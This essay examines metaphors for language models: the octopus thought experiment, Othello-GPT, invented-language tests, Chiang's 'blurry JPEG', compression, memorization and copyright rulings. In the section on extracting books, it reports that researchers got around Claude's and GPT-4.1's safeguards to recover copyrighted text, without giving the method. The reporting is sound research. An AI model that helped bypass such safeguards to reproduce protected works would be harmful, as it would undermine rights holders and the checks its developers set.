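E is the set of expressions, and I is the set of communicative intents, the things speakers want to get across. M contains the pair (e, i) whenever a speaker can use the expression e to convey the intent i. Understanding an utterance means recovering i from e. A model trained on text gets an enormous number of examples of e but none of i. Bender (2022) writes in slides for a talk that the "only input is form". Bender and Koller conclude that a model cannot learn meaning from such training, however much text it is given.

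They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it is excellent at finding statistical patterns. After listening long enough, it can predict quite accurately how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering A itself.

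O handles small talk well because it has heard many similar exchanges. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends B the instructions and asks how B's turned out. O doesn't know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to and could not build the catapult, but it can still send the kind of congratulations that B usually sends, which may satisfy A. Bender and Koller say that A is then supplying the meaning of the reply. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks B how to make a weapon from them. O has no useful answer, because nothing like this has ever come through the cable. If A survives, A discovers that O isn't B.

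Bender and Koller sent the bear message to GPT-2 and got useless replies. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, but this doesn't refute Bender and Koller, because chatbots are trained on text that includes hiking guides, while O had only listened to two people who never discussed bears. A fair test needs a situation that the training text doesn't cover. The text covers so much that such situations are hard to find, so researchers have had to invent them.

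The claim that no amount of form can teach meaning has a different weakness. People don't choose their words at random, and what they write depends partly on what the world is like. Suppose O wonders whether coconuts are hard (H₁) or soft (H₂). Bayes' rule gives the odds after reading the messages:

P(H₁ | text) / P(H₂ | text) = [P(H₁) / P(H₂)] × [P(text | H₁) / P(text | H₂)]

O can learn something about coconuts without touching one. A message about a coconut denting the roof, for example, is more probable if coconuts are hard. Ten independent messages, each twice as probable if coconuts are hard as if they are not, raise the odds that coconuts are hard by a factor of 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

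Bender and Koller could answer that O needs to know what hardness is before it can consider these two hypotheses, and that without this knowledge it learns only that "coconut" turns up near "dented". This is a good reply, and it shows that the dispute is partly about definitions. O can't learn meaning under the definition Bender and Koller chose, but it could learn a lot of meaning if, as some philosophers hold, a word's meaning consists largely of its relations to other words.

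In slides for a medical audience, Bender answers the objection that children learn language by hearing it. She says that babies need interaction, and that hearing a language only on television or radio is not enough. Children's success is therefore not evidence that a model can learn from text alone, though their need for interaction is not evidence that a model will fail, because a model learns very differently and from far more words than a child will ever hear.

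### Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested what a network can learn from form by training a small GPT-type network on games of the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The network received only lists of squares, such as "F5, D6, C3", without the board, the colours or the rules. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, it predicted an illegal move about 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training.

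The legal moves depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and one move can change the colours of many discs. To test whether the network kept track of these colours, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activity as input and predict whether a given square is black, white or empty. The best probes were wrong on only 1.7% of squares.

A probe can also detect information that the network never uses. To rule this out, the researchers altered the internal activity until the probe detected a disc of the other colour, then let the network continue. Its predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach, so those predictions could not have come from stored sequences of moves. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the network represented the board more simply than it had first appeared to. It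 recorded each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white.

Later work has been less favorable. In 2024, researchers who examined the network's parts described a "bag of heuristics", many local rules that each cover a few squares, rather than one compact procedure for updating the board. That same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on the turns that taxis had made in Manhattan. The networks almost always proposed legal turns, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from their predictions contained many streets that do not exist. The networks also did much worse when forced to take detours.

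Othello-GPT shows that a network trained only to continue strings can develop an internal model of what produced them. The taxi networks show that a network can predict almost perfectly without having a good internal model. Neither experiment refutes the octopus argument, because an Othello position follows entirely from the list of moves and the network has had no contact with actual discs. But anyone who says that training on form can only teach a network which forms go together has to explain how Othello-GPT came to track a board.

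### Rules that nobody has used before

Large chatbots are harder to study in this way because nobody knows everything in their training data. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, a University of Vermont study, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) get around this by using invented languages. They test what they call the strong stochastic parrot hypothesis, the claim that fairly superficial regularities, such as which tokens occur together, ultimately explain whatever a model does. In their tasks, a model that follows the meaning of the instructions has to write something that these regularities make very unlikely.

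The paper compares five models. Two are the same network, Qwen3-32B, with its chain of thought switched on ("thinking") and off. The others are OLMo 2, whose training data is public; Llama 3 70B, a base model; and an OpenAI model, which the paper's text calls GPT-4o but its table of models lists as the original GPT-4 from 2023. Each model produced 50 outputs per rule. The prompts described the rules in ordinary English and gave no example outputs.

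The story rules use pairs of letters that are rare in English, such as VF, PX and ZD. The first prompt asks only for a short story. The second lists the rare pairs, mentions that one could build a language from them, and asks for a story in English. The third gives the same list and asks for a story in the new language. A model that merely echoes unusual material in its prompt should use the rare pairs about equally often after the second and third prompts. The table gives the median share of rare pairs among all the letter pairs in a story. The last column gives scores on a harder task, explained below, where 1 is perfect.

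| Model | Ordinary story | Pairs listed, English requested | Pairs listed, new language requested | Score on the digit language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI model | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% | 0.06 |
| Qwen, thinking | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% | 0.65 |
| Qwen, not thinking | 0% | 4.2% | 39.6% | 0.06 or less |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% | 0 |
| Llama (base model) | 0% | 0% | 0.04% | 0 |

The percentages for Llama and for Qwen without thinking come from raw outputs. For the other models, the researchers first removed text that was not part of the story. Four of the five models used the rare pairs far more when the prompt required them than when it merely mentioned them. Llama did not reliably distinguish the two cases.

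The double-verb rules require a story in English in which every clause has a second, irrelevant verb ending in "-qw". The easiest way to comply is to add a verb that fits the sentence anyway, or even to repeat the main one. A stricter version of the prompt therefore adds that the extra verb should feel random. Zimmerman and colleagues measured how close the two verbs were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is identical. The median was about 0.9 for most models under the first prompt. Under the stricter prompt it fell for every model, to between 0.17 and 0.34 after undoing the rescaling in the paper's summary of scores. The models had changed a relation between meanings in response to the instructions. They placed the marker less reliably. One output, "The king lovedqw sleep his daughter dearly", has the ending on the main verb instead of the extra one.

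The translation rules have a correct answer that anyone can check. In language A, the verb comes last, there are no pronouns, and the endings -qw, -jx and -kz mark the past, present and future. In language B, the verb comes between subject and object, and "px" means "she". The endings are the same three but with different meanings: -jx is now the past, -kz the present and -qw the future. Language B also describes relatives through time. John's grandfather is "vfmqimqiJohn", or "he-before-before-John". The model has to translate this from A into B:

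Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw.

The prompt explains that this means "Mary spoke to her mother. Her mother smiled", and that the verb roots are the same in both languages. Removing the past ending -qw leaves the roots "gjyqazk" and "qto". The past ending in B is -jx, so the verbs become "gjyqazkjx" and "qtojx". Copying the ending from the source would give "will speak" and "will smile". The prompt does not give the word for "mother", and the model has to work it out from the grandfather. If he is two steps before John, then Mary's mother is one step before Mary, and she is female, which gives "pxmqiMary". Moving the verb to the middle completes the translation:

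Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.

In the last task, dan-1, the model translates "Her mother's cat was happy. His cat's father was sad." into a language written only in digits and punctuation, where 0 is the space between words and 8 is "cat". 5 marks both female gender and the past tense, so it appears in "her" (354) and "was" (95). The prompt spells out the digits as words, so the model can't copy them. Only Qwen with thinking came close, with a median score of 0.65. It produced the exact answer in some of its attempts at the translation rules.

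The models very likely had not seen these tasks before. Zimmerman and colleagues searched eight large training collections for 19 strings from their prompts and answers. They found a match for only one, in unrelated texts such as an embroidery software manual. They also looked up which token most often followed the start of each translation in those collections. In 11 of 12 variations, that token was not part of the correct answer, and in the other it matched only loosely.

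An exact answer in a language invented for the experiment is strong evidence against the surface-statistics hypothesis. The averages are weaker evidence. All five models came closer to the correct translation from A to B than random strings did, but a model that just copied the source sentence would too, since the two sentences share most of their letters. The digit language removes this shortcut, and OLMo and Llama had median scores of zero on it. The paper says its results count against the hypothesis "even for base-model LLMs", but Llama is the only base model it tested, and the main evidence in Llama's case is the change in its verb pairs.

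The study also has practical weaknesses. A copying mistake left the second story prompt with two variants instead of three, and its wording differs from the third prompt's in more than the instruction. The paper is a preprint that reports only part of the planned analysis, and none of the models is recent.

Zimmerman and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof that models can sometimes follow the meaning of an instruction when it conflicts with familiar patterns. They don't claim that models do this reliably, reason, or understand as people do, and they call the models' behaviour "meaning-mediated" without saying what happens inside the network. They also found that models did worse as the required text looked less like English, which fits the earlier evidence that models make more errors when the right answer is unlikely text. These findings don't refute Bender and Koller's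 thesis, because translating from A into B means turning one string into another, and a clever enough octopus could do that without knowing what a mother is.

### Imitating someone who thinks aloud

The large gap between the two versions of Qwen on the digit language suggests that models gain something when they can write out intermediate steps. Kempt and Lavie (2026) build a philosophical argument on this idea in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*. They think "stochastic parrot" was a good description of models that had only learned to predict text, but that it doesn't fit newer models that write a chain of thought, test an approach, notice a mistake and try again. Unlike a parrot, which learns nothing from hearing itself talk, these models use what they have just written to solve the next part of the problem.

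Kempt and Lavie's central claim is that reasoning can be a behaviour. They argue that someone who solves problems by imitating the steps of people who reason well is reasoning, even without grasping why the steps work. People do this all the time when they use a rule of thumb. Kempt and Lavie add that it would be odd to demand more of a model than of most people, who don't reason like Aristotle, Newton or Terence Tao either.

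Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg argue that people have beliefs about causes that go beyond their data, and that these beliefs let them reject an impossible claim even when it resembles many true ones, which a system limited to data can't do. Kempt and Lavie accept this as an explanation of why models still make mistakes that common sense would prevent. They call simulated reasoning brittle and say that some kinds of reasoning may remain out of its reach. But they reject the inference that models must be worse at solving problems because they reason differently from humans. That inference needs evidence from actual problems, and the parrot metaphor makes such evidence look unnecessary.

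One experiment they cite is a problem for their own account. On some tasks, a model did just as well when meaningless filler tokens replaced its written reasoning, so the benefit there came from the extra computation and not from imitating a person who thinks aloud. A chain of thought that looks like reasoning is therefore not proof that the reasoning in it produced the answer.

### From "only statistics" to "cannot understand"

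None of these experiments would impress someone who thinks that statistics can't amount to understanding, however well a model performs. In These Times' *What's Really Artificial About AI is AI Itself* gives a typical description from Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, in which a language model is extensive information about which words are similar and which are likely to appear in which contexts. As an argument, the slogan "mere statistics" needs something like these premises:

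1. A language model learns only statistics about word forms.
2. Whatever a system does with such statistics is also only statistics.
3. Nothing that is only statistics is understanding.
4. Therefore, a language model does not understand.

"Statistics" can mean two things in this argument. In a narrow sense, it means counts of which words occur together. A table of such counts plainly does not understand anything, so premise 3 is plausible. But premise 2 is then false, because Othello-GPT learned from lists of moves to track the board, and the state of the board is not a count of anything in those lists. In a broad sense, "statistics" covers anything a system computes with numbers that it learned from data. Premise 2 is then true, but premise 3 is unsupported, because it now amounts to the claim that no system of this kind could understand, whatever it computes, which is what the argument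 was supposed to prove.

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner call this kind of mistake the redescription fallacy. A critic commits it by concluding that a system lacks some ability merely because its workings can be described in simpler terms, such as matrix multiplication or next-token prediction. Their example is a piano, which can produce harmony even though it can be described as hammers hitting strings. The inference works only if the critic also shows that no system fitting the simpler description can have the ability.

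The same argument would prove that people don't understand anything. A brain consists of neurons that fire when their inputs are strong enough, and no single neuron understands English. Mark Liberman's description of language models, quoted earlier, as matrix products with simple steps in between is like describing the brain as cells exchanging chemicals. Both descriptions are accurate, and neither includes understanding as a component.

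This comparison is often pushed too far. It shows that the argument from "only statistics" is invalid, but the argument's conclusion could still be true. A pocket calculator also consists of atoms, and nobody thinks it understands arithmetic. We know, without looking at their neurons, that people understand things, so a description in terms of neurons must leave something out. We have no such independent knowledge about language models.

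In *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), Alex Grzankowski, Geoff Keeling, Henry Shevlin and Winnie Street examine two better ways of arguing that language models have no minds. One is to show that an impressive ability isn't robust. If a model solves a puzzle but fails when someone changes an irrelevant detail, it probably lacks the ability its success suggested. The other is to explain the behaviour by its origin. If a chatbot says it is lonely because its training text is full of lonely people, the claim is no longer much evidence of loneliness.

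The paper finds both strategies powerful but neither decisive, because people's abilities also fail under odd conditions and a system's history does not by itself determine what it can do now. It takes the modest position that a model can reasonably be said to know or believe something, provided that "knows" is meant in an undemanding sense and the description is dropped if evidence turns up against it. It recommends much more caution about consciousness. This division is sensible because a claim about knowledge leads to predictions about what the model will get right, while it is much less clear what would count as evidence for an inner life.

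### What the critics can still say

The critics' best reply is that language models have no contact with the world. A person who warns you about a hot stove has felt heat, while a model trained on text has only been trained on descriptions of it. This objection identifies a real gap and does not depend on the word "statistics". Experiments can test how large the gap is. In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 small worlds written out as text, such as a grid with a marker in one position. From a few examples of words such as "left", the largest model could often work out related words such as "right". This suggests that the model already represented how such words relate to each other and needed only a few examples to link them to the small worlds.

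The reply also applies less and less to the systems people use. Bender and Koller allowed that a model might learn some meaning if its training included more than form. Many current chatbots train on images as well as text, although seeing a photograph of a stove is still not the same as burning a finger on one.

Bender (2024) still maintains that language models have no communicative intent and that their coherence is "in the eye of the beholder". In an interview with El Español, *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she explains why the illusion of a mind is so strong. People draw on context and knowledge when they produce language, so readers automatically imagine a mind behind any text. She says companies encourage this by having chatbots write "I" and by showing the moving dots that appear when a human correspondent is typing. Her account explains why fluent text is weak evidence of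 a mind, but it doesn't establish that language models lack one, since readers would imagine a mind either way.

Gebru and Bender also address the newer results in *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, the Turkish version of an article they wrote for *MIT Technology Review* in September 2026. They ask why companies concentrate on mathematics and programming. Part of their answer is that solutions in these fields can be verified, so developers can tune a system without paying people to inspect and label every output. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that progress in mathematics will carry over to fields where answers are harder to check. But it only concerns which tasks suit the training. The comparison to a parrot still fits poorly with a system that writes correct proofs, even if that system only manipulates forms.

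In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans reply that it is a mistake to think of these models as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. We can ask what a library contains and who can use it without asking whether it understands its books. On this view, the important questions about language models are likewise what they do to the human knowledge that passes through them and who benefits.

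Calling a language model a cultural technology is the most useful of the deflationary descriptions, because it does not depend on denying that the model has some ability. A model could track an Othello board and still be a cultural technology. The description also implies that models should be better at passing on what people already know than at discovering something new. Gopnik and two colleagues tested this in 2023 by asking participants to draw a circle without a compass, offering them a ruler, which people associate with compasses, or a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults chose the teapot more often than the language models did. Those models are now several generations old, so the result mainly shows how to test the view.

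The comparison with a library has a limit. No library could translate the sentence about Mary's mother, because no book contains language B. Qwen could do it by applying what it had learned from existing languages to rules it had just read. Farrell and colleagues could rightly say that Qwen was using other people's knowledge of grammar, but a human linguist would do the same.

### When statistics would be a limit

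To show that "it is statistics" implies a real limit, a critic has to name something that a system trained this way cannot do and explain why. Bayes' rule gives one example. If every possible text is as probable under one hypothesis as under another, the likelihood ratio is always 1, and no amount of reading changes the odds. Suppose one of the islanders has a private word for a colour and uses it only in ways that fit red and green equally well. O will never find out which colour it is, however intelligent O is. This limit follows from logic, but it is narrow, because it applies to particular facts that the text gives no evidence about. One new message comparing the colour to grass would remove it.

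A mathematical proof could establish a broader limit. Kempt and Lavie discuss a result by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who argue that recreating human-like cognition by computation would require impossible amounts of resources, even under idealized conditions. This is the right kind of result, because it connects how a method works to something the method can't achieve. But it concerns human-like cognition as a whole and doesn't identify which tasks a language model will fail at, so it can't help anyone decide whether to trust a model's translation or proof.

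Evidence about a particular ability has to come from experiments like the one in Vermont, repeated under conditions that give the models a fair chance. Researchers would give models the same problem in familiar and unfamiliar forms. The critic's case becomes strong if models keep failing on the unfamiliar form even when they are larger, have had more training and can write out their steps. It becomes stronger still if changes to the network's internal activity show that the network was using only the familiar wording. A single failure proves much less. Qwen's score of no more than 0.06 on the digit language without its chain of thought would, by itself, have looked like a limit of statistical learning, but the same network with the same parameters scored 0.65 when it used its chain of thought.

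## Blurry JPEG: lossy compression of the web

A language model takes up far less space than its training text, so much of that text must be missing from it. Ted Chiang's comparison of ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG describes how the model makes up for the missing part. It is the easiest of the four metaphors to test, because compression has its own mathematical measurements, and researchers have made many of them on language models since he wrote.

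### The photocopier that changed the numbers

Chiang begins with a 2013 incident in which workers at a German construction company copied a house's floor plan on a Xerox machine and noticed that the numbers had changed. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. The machine compressed its scan of each page before printing. To save space, it stored a single image for all the parts of a page that looked alike, and it had treated the three labels as the same. The wrong numbers were printed sharply, without the smearing that would have warned the workers of an error.

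He then asks the reader to imagine being about to lose the internet forever, with enough disk space to save only 1% of the web's text. Lossless compression, which allows exact recovery, can't shrink the text that far. A lossy program might manage it by storing statistical regularities instead of words. It couldn't find an exact quotation, but it could answer questions with the gist of the original text. On this view, hallucinations are compression artifacts, like the copier's incorrect numbers. With 99% of the original gone, the program has to make up much of what it returns. It does this by interpolation, as image software fills in a lost pixel by averaging its neighbours.

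The copier is a better comparison than the JPEG of the title because a hallucination doesn't look bad the way a badly compressed photograph does. Chiang acknowledges that the blur in ChatGPT's answers does not make the picture look less sharp.

Chiang also uses compression to explain why ChatGPT seems to understand things. When a student puts an idea in her own words, teachers take it as a sign that she understands it, since she could recite the textbook without understanding it. Chiang argues that ChatGPT rephrases text because it doesn't have the original wording, and that readers mistake this for a sign of learning.

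Chiang allows that compression could lead to understanding. The best way to compress a file of a million sums is probably to work out the rules of arithmetic and store a calculator, which would also solve sums not in the file. But GPT-3 got only about 10% of five-digit sums right, and its mistakes suggested that it did not carry the 1. He concluded that it had only a superficial approximation of arithmetic.

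The calculator argument is good, but GPT-3's arithmetic errors are weak evidence against language models in general, because it usually had to answer at once, without room to write down the carried digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku, as described earlier, adds small numbers with reusable parts, which differs from both looking up stored sums and calculating as a calculator does. The mathematics of compression is the place to start in asking whether compression pushes models toward rules during training.

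### Why a better predictor is a better compressor

Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.5, "Sydney" 0.25, and all other tokens together 0.25. A method called arithmetic coding divides the numbers between 0 and 1 in the same proportions. Canberra gets the numbers from 0 to 0.5, Sydney gets 0.5 to 0.75, and the other tokens share the rest. In binary, every number in Canberra's half begins 0.0, and every number in Sydney's quarter begins 0.10. After the point, the digit 0 is therefore enough to identify Canberra, while Sydney needs two digits, 1 and then 0.

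For the next token, the coder divides the chosen interval again, and so on to the end of the text. Each token shrinks the interval by a factor equal to its probability, so the final width is the probability of the whole text. Picking out an interval of width w takes about −log₂ w binary digits, which gives

code length ≈ −log₂ P(t₁, …, tₙ)

Each token with probability p therefore adds −log₂ p bits, the same as its pretraining penalty. To decompress the text, a computer runs the same model, gets the same intervals and reads off the tokens one at a time. The result is exact even if the model predicts badly, but bad predictions make the code longer. Pretraining improves the predictions, so it also makes the model a better lossless compressor.

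Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tested this with Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter language model. They compressed a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, small greyscale pieces of photographs, and recorded speech. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, excluding the size of the compressor.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | Photographs | Speech |
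|---|---|---|---|
| gzip (general purpose) | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 (general purpose) | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| PNG (made for images) | 42.9% | 58.5% | 32.2% |
| FLAC (made for audio) | 89.5% | 61.9% | 30.9% |
| Small transformer trained on Wikipedia | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

(The paper's abstract gives somewhat lower figures for Chinchilla, 43.4% on photographs and 16.4% on speech.) Chinchilla did this although it could process only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the conventional programs could use the whole file.

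Chinchilla does far worse if the compressor's own size is counted. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, so the model and the compressed gigabyte of Wikipedia together are about 140 times the size of the original text. The Hutter Prize, a contest to compress that same gigabyte, counts the program's size, and the record when Chiang wrote was 115 megabytes, or 11.5% of the original. Chinchilla saves 24 percentage points compared with gzip, so it would need to compress nearly 600 gigabytes of similar text to save as much space as the model takes up.

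### What a ratio of 430 to 1 leaves out

Pretraining texts are much larger than that. A model with 70 billion parameters, again at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes. If it was trained on 15 trillion tokens, at about 4 bytes per token, the text takes up 60 terabytes, a ratio of about 430 to 1. This is well above the hundred to one in Chiang's thought experiment, and it seems to imply that 99.8% of the text is gone.

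The training text takes up 60 terabytes on disk but contains far less information than that, because English is predictable and the web is repetitive. If all of it compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Chinchilla, the resulting code would take up about 5 terabytes, a ratio of about 12 to 1. A computer could recover every word from that code and the model. A chatbot has only the model, so it lacks the record of which continuation the writer chose wherever several were plausible. The missing detail may be only whether the writer chose "big" or "large", but it may also be a date or the area of a room.

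The 430 to 1 ratio is also an average. A model could reach it by keeping a little of every text, or by keeping a few books whole and almost nothing of the rest.

### How much a parameter can store

It is harder than it sounds to measure how much a model has memorized. If a chatbot correctly gives the 31 digits of 2¹⁰⁰, it may have stored them or worked them out. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, separate the two by means of code length. They take a reference model that knows the general patterns of the data and ask how many bits the trained model saves beyond it:

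memorization of x = (bits needed for x with the reference model) − (bits needed for x with both models)

Anything that follows from general patterns cancels out, and what remains is specific to that text.

To find the maximum, they trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each string 704. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters memorized at most about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings. Across models, the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits of precision instead of 16 raised the average limit only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

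If the figure held for a model with 70 billion parameters, its capacity would be about 250 billion bits, or 32 gigabytes. For 15 trillion training tokens, that is one bit for every 60 tokens, so the model could not have memorized most of its training text. This is a long extrapolation, because the capacity experiments used models with at most 20 million parameters. The figure also depends on the method. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels, though a smaller figure would strengthen the conclusion.

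Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with real text, and the results are relevant to Chiang's calculator example. The models memorized individual passages until they were full. When given more text than they could hold, they memorized less of particular passages and became better at predicting text they had not seen. One explanation the researchers offer is that a model without room to store each passage separately has to store what the passages have in common. Lack of space would then be a reason why models generalize, whereas in the JPEG metaphor it is only a reason why they make mistakes. The experiment doesn't show how deep the shared patterns go, and a pattern could be as shallow as "supply is low" being followed by "prices rise".

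### Some books whole, most hardly at all

Chiang was wrong about some texts when he wrote that anyone looking for an exact sequence in ChatGPT would only ever get an approximation. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 200 books from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000, to test 14 models whose parameters are public. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They repeated this from starting points throughout the book, and counted a passage as memorized if the probability was at least 0.1%.

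A model that gave each of the 50 tokens a probability of 0.9 would reach only 0.5% for the whole passage, so the threshold is stricter than it sounds. The researchers also checked it on books that the models could not have memorized. For a novel published after Meta trained its Llama 3.1 models, no passage reached even a trillionth of the threshold, apart from text such as the copyright notice and popular quotations. Phi-4, a Microsoft model not trained on whole copyrighted books, could continue a book from the collection only where the book quoted something famous, such as the King James Bible.

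Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from Books3, but nearly all of *1984* and the first Harry Potter book. Passages that the model had at least a 50% chance of reproducing covered 43% of *Harry Potter*, and it could write out nearly the whole book from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a fantasy novel by one of the writers who sued Meta, such passages covered 0.12%. Most books in the sample were closer to *Sandman Slim* than to *Harry Potter*. An older model, Pythia 12B, had memorized hardly any of either book.

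A model with a capacity of one bit per 60 tokens could still store a whole novel, because its capacity need not be spread evenly across texts. *Harry Potter* has very roughly 100,000 tokens. At the rate Chinchilla achieved on Wikipedia, an exact copy would need about 270,000 bits, or a millionth of the estimated capacity of a 70-billion-parameter model. Cooper and colleagues say that nobody fully understands why a model memorizes one text and not another. They expected popular books to be memorized more because other pages quote them, and repetition is the most likely explanation.

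Commercial chatbots have safeguards against reciting copyrighted books, but they do not always work. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025 for *Extracting books from production language models*. In the longest near-verbatim copies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book, Gemini 2.5 Pro 76.8%, Grok 3 70.3% and GPT-4.1 4.0%. The researchers had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. They used different settings for each system, so the percentages do not show which systems memorized more. Most of their experiments with other books recovered 10% or less of the text.

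A language model's blur is much less even than a JPEG's. It may reproduce one page perfectly and invent the next, with equal fluency. A user who finds that a chatbot quotes a famous book correctly every time has learned little about how accurately it will quote an obscure one.

### Is the model a copy?

Courts have had to decide whether a model's parameters contain copies of the works used to train it. Cooper and colleagues describe how both sides simplify the technology. Authors call language models giant copying machines, and companies defend themselves against infringement claims by replying that the models contain only statistical correlations. Critics use much the same description, "mere statistics", to belittle the models.

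GEMA, which manages the rights of German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train GPT-4 and GPT-4o. According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, asking ChatGPT for a song's lyrics by title could be enough to get large parts of them almost word for word. On 11 November 2025, the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour. It held that the model's parameters reproduced the lyrics, even though they stored them as probability values, and that GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. According to Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law*, the court also rejected OpenAI's defence under the European exception for text and data mining, because the exception covers temporary analysis and not lasting copies.

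OpenAI is appealing the ruling. In Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026), a radio news item from April, the company says the ruling rests on a misunderstanding because its models learn statistical relationships and do not store copies that anyone can simply call up.

The same court ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, in a case Rath (2026) reported at the end of July in *Klage der Gema*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files. Chiang had used the JPEG comparison to suggest that ChatGPT offers less than the original, but in court the comparison helps the original's owners because a compressed copy of a song is still a copy.

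A week before the GEMA ruling, the High Court in London had reached a different conclusion about the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty Images, a photo agency, argued that the model's parameters were Getty's photographs in a transformed form, while the developer, Stability AI, argued that nobody could turn them back into photographs (BananaIP, *Images Copyright and AI Getty Vs. Stable Diffusion*). The judge held that an "infringing copy" must at some time have contained or stored a copy of the work, and found that the model never had (Mondaq, *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*). She gave Getty permission to appeal on this point in December 2025 (Mondaq, *Getty Images v. Stability AI*), and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced the hearing in the Court of Appeal.

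These rulings conflict on the law, but the courts also had different evidence. The Munich judges had seen ChatGPT produce the lyrics on request. Getty had dropped its claim about infringing outputs after Stability AI blocked the prompts, so the London judge considered the model without them. In two American cases about training on books, Ahmed and colleagues note, the plaintiffs did not show that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their works. The measurements suggest that there is no general answer to whether a model is a copy of its training text, since Llama 3.1 70B contains *1984* in a sense in which it does not contain *Sandman Slim*.

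An adviser to the European Union's highest court has suggested that Google could be liable when its chatbot Gemini gives infringing answers (Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*). A court can hold Google liable for the chatbot's output without deciding what the model's parameters contain.

### Frozen concentrate

A week after Chiang's essay, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow proposed frozen orange juice concentrate as an alternative metaphor in Computational Complexity's *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023). He argued that ChatGPT, unlike a JPEG, doesn't need to recover a particular original, because there are many ways to write a good encyclopedia article and the existing one is just an example. In his metaphor, training removes the randomness from human writing as a factory removes the water from orange juice. Generating text puts randomness back in,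 much as adding different water to the concentrate makes a drink much like the original.

Fortnow states this in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. K(x), the complexity of a text x, is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Such a program can often work in two parts:

K(x) ≈ |p| + log₂ m

Here p is a short program that describes a set of m similar texts, |p| is its length in bits, and log₂ m is the bits needed to pick x out of the set. If there were a million equally good articles about Canberra, picking out the one on Wikipedia would take 20 bits. The program p is the concentrate and the 20 bits are the water. In the earlier calculation, p corresponds roughly to the 140-gigabyte model, and the bits that pick out one text correspond roughly to the missing 5 terabytes of code.

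This is a better description of how chatbots write, and it explains why a paraphrase needn't be a degraded quotation. It works less well for facts. An article about Canberra can open in many ways, but only one date for the city's founding is correct. If the rest of the text doesn't settle the date, the model has to fill it in at random, as it does the opening sentence. A different opening does no harm, but a different date is the kind of error the photocopier made. Fortnow accepts that real systems fall short of the ideal program and will make mistakes. A reader commenting on his post defended Chiang by saying that the "original picture" is the knowledge in the training text, not its exact wording. With that amendment, the two metaphors are compatible, and the JPEG is more useful for someone checking a fact.

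### Answers with no original

Neither metaphor explains much about what a chatbot does with new input. A JPEG viewer can only display the picture in the file, whereas a chatbot can summarize a contract that a lawyer finished this morning and that isn't on the web. Qwen's translation into a language invented for the experiment is a stricter example, because the language's rules were new as well. Newer systems have also produced new mathematical proofs.

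In the compression experiment, Chinchilla also compressed photographs better than PNG and speech better than FLAC, although its training data consisted of text, possibly with a few images or sounds encoded as characters. A blurry copy of the web's text would not help compress a grey-scale photograph. Delétang and colleagues attribute the result to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up the pattern of a sequence from its beginning and uses it to predict the rest. The small transformer trained only on Wikipedia could not do this, and its compressed photographs were more than twice as large as the originals.

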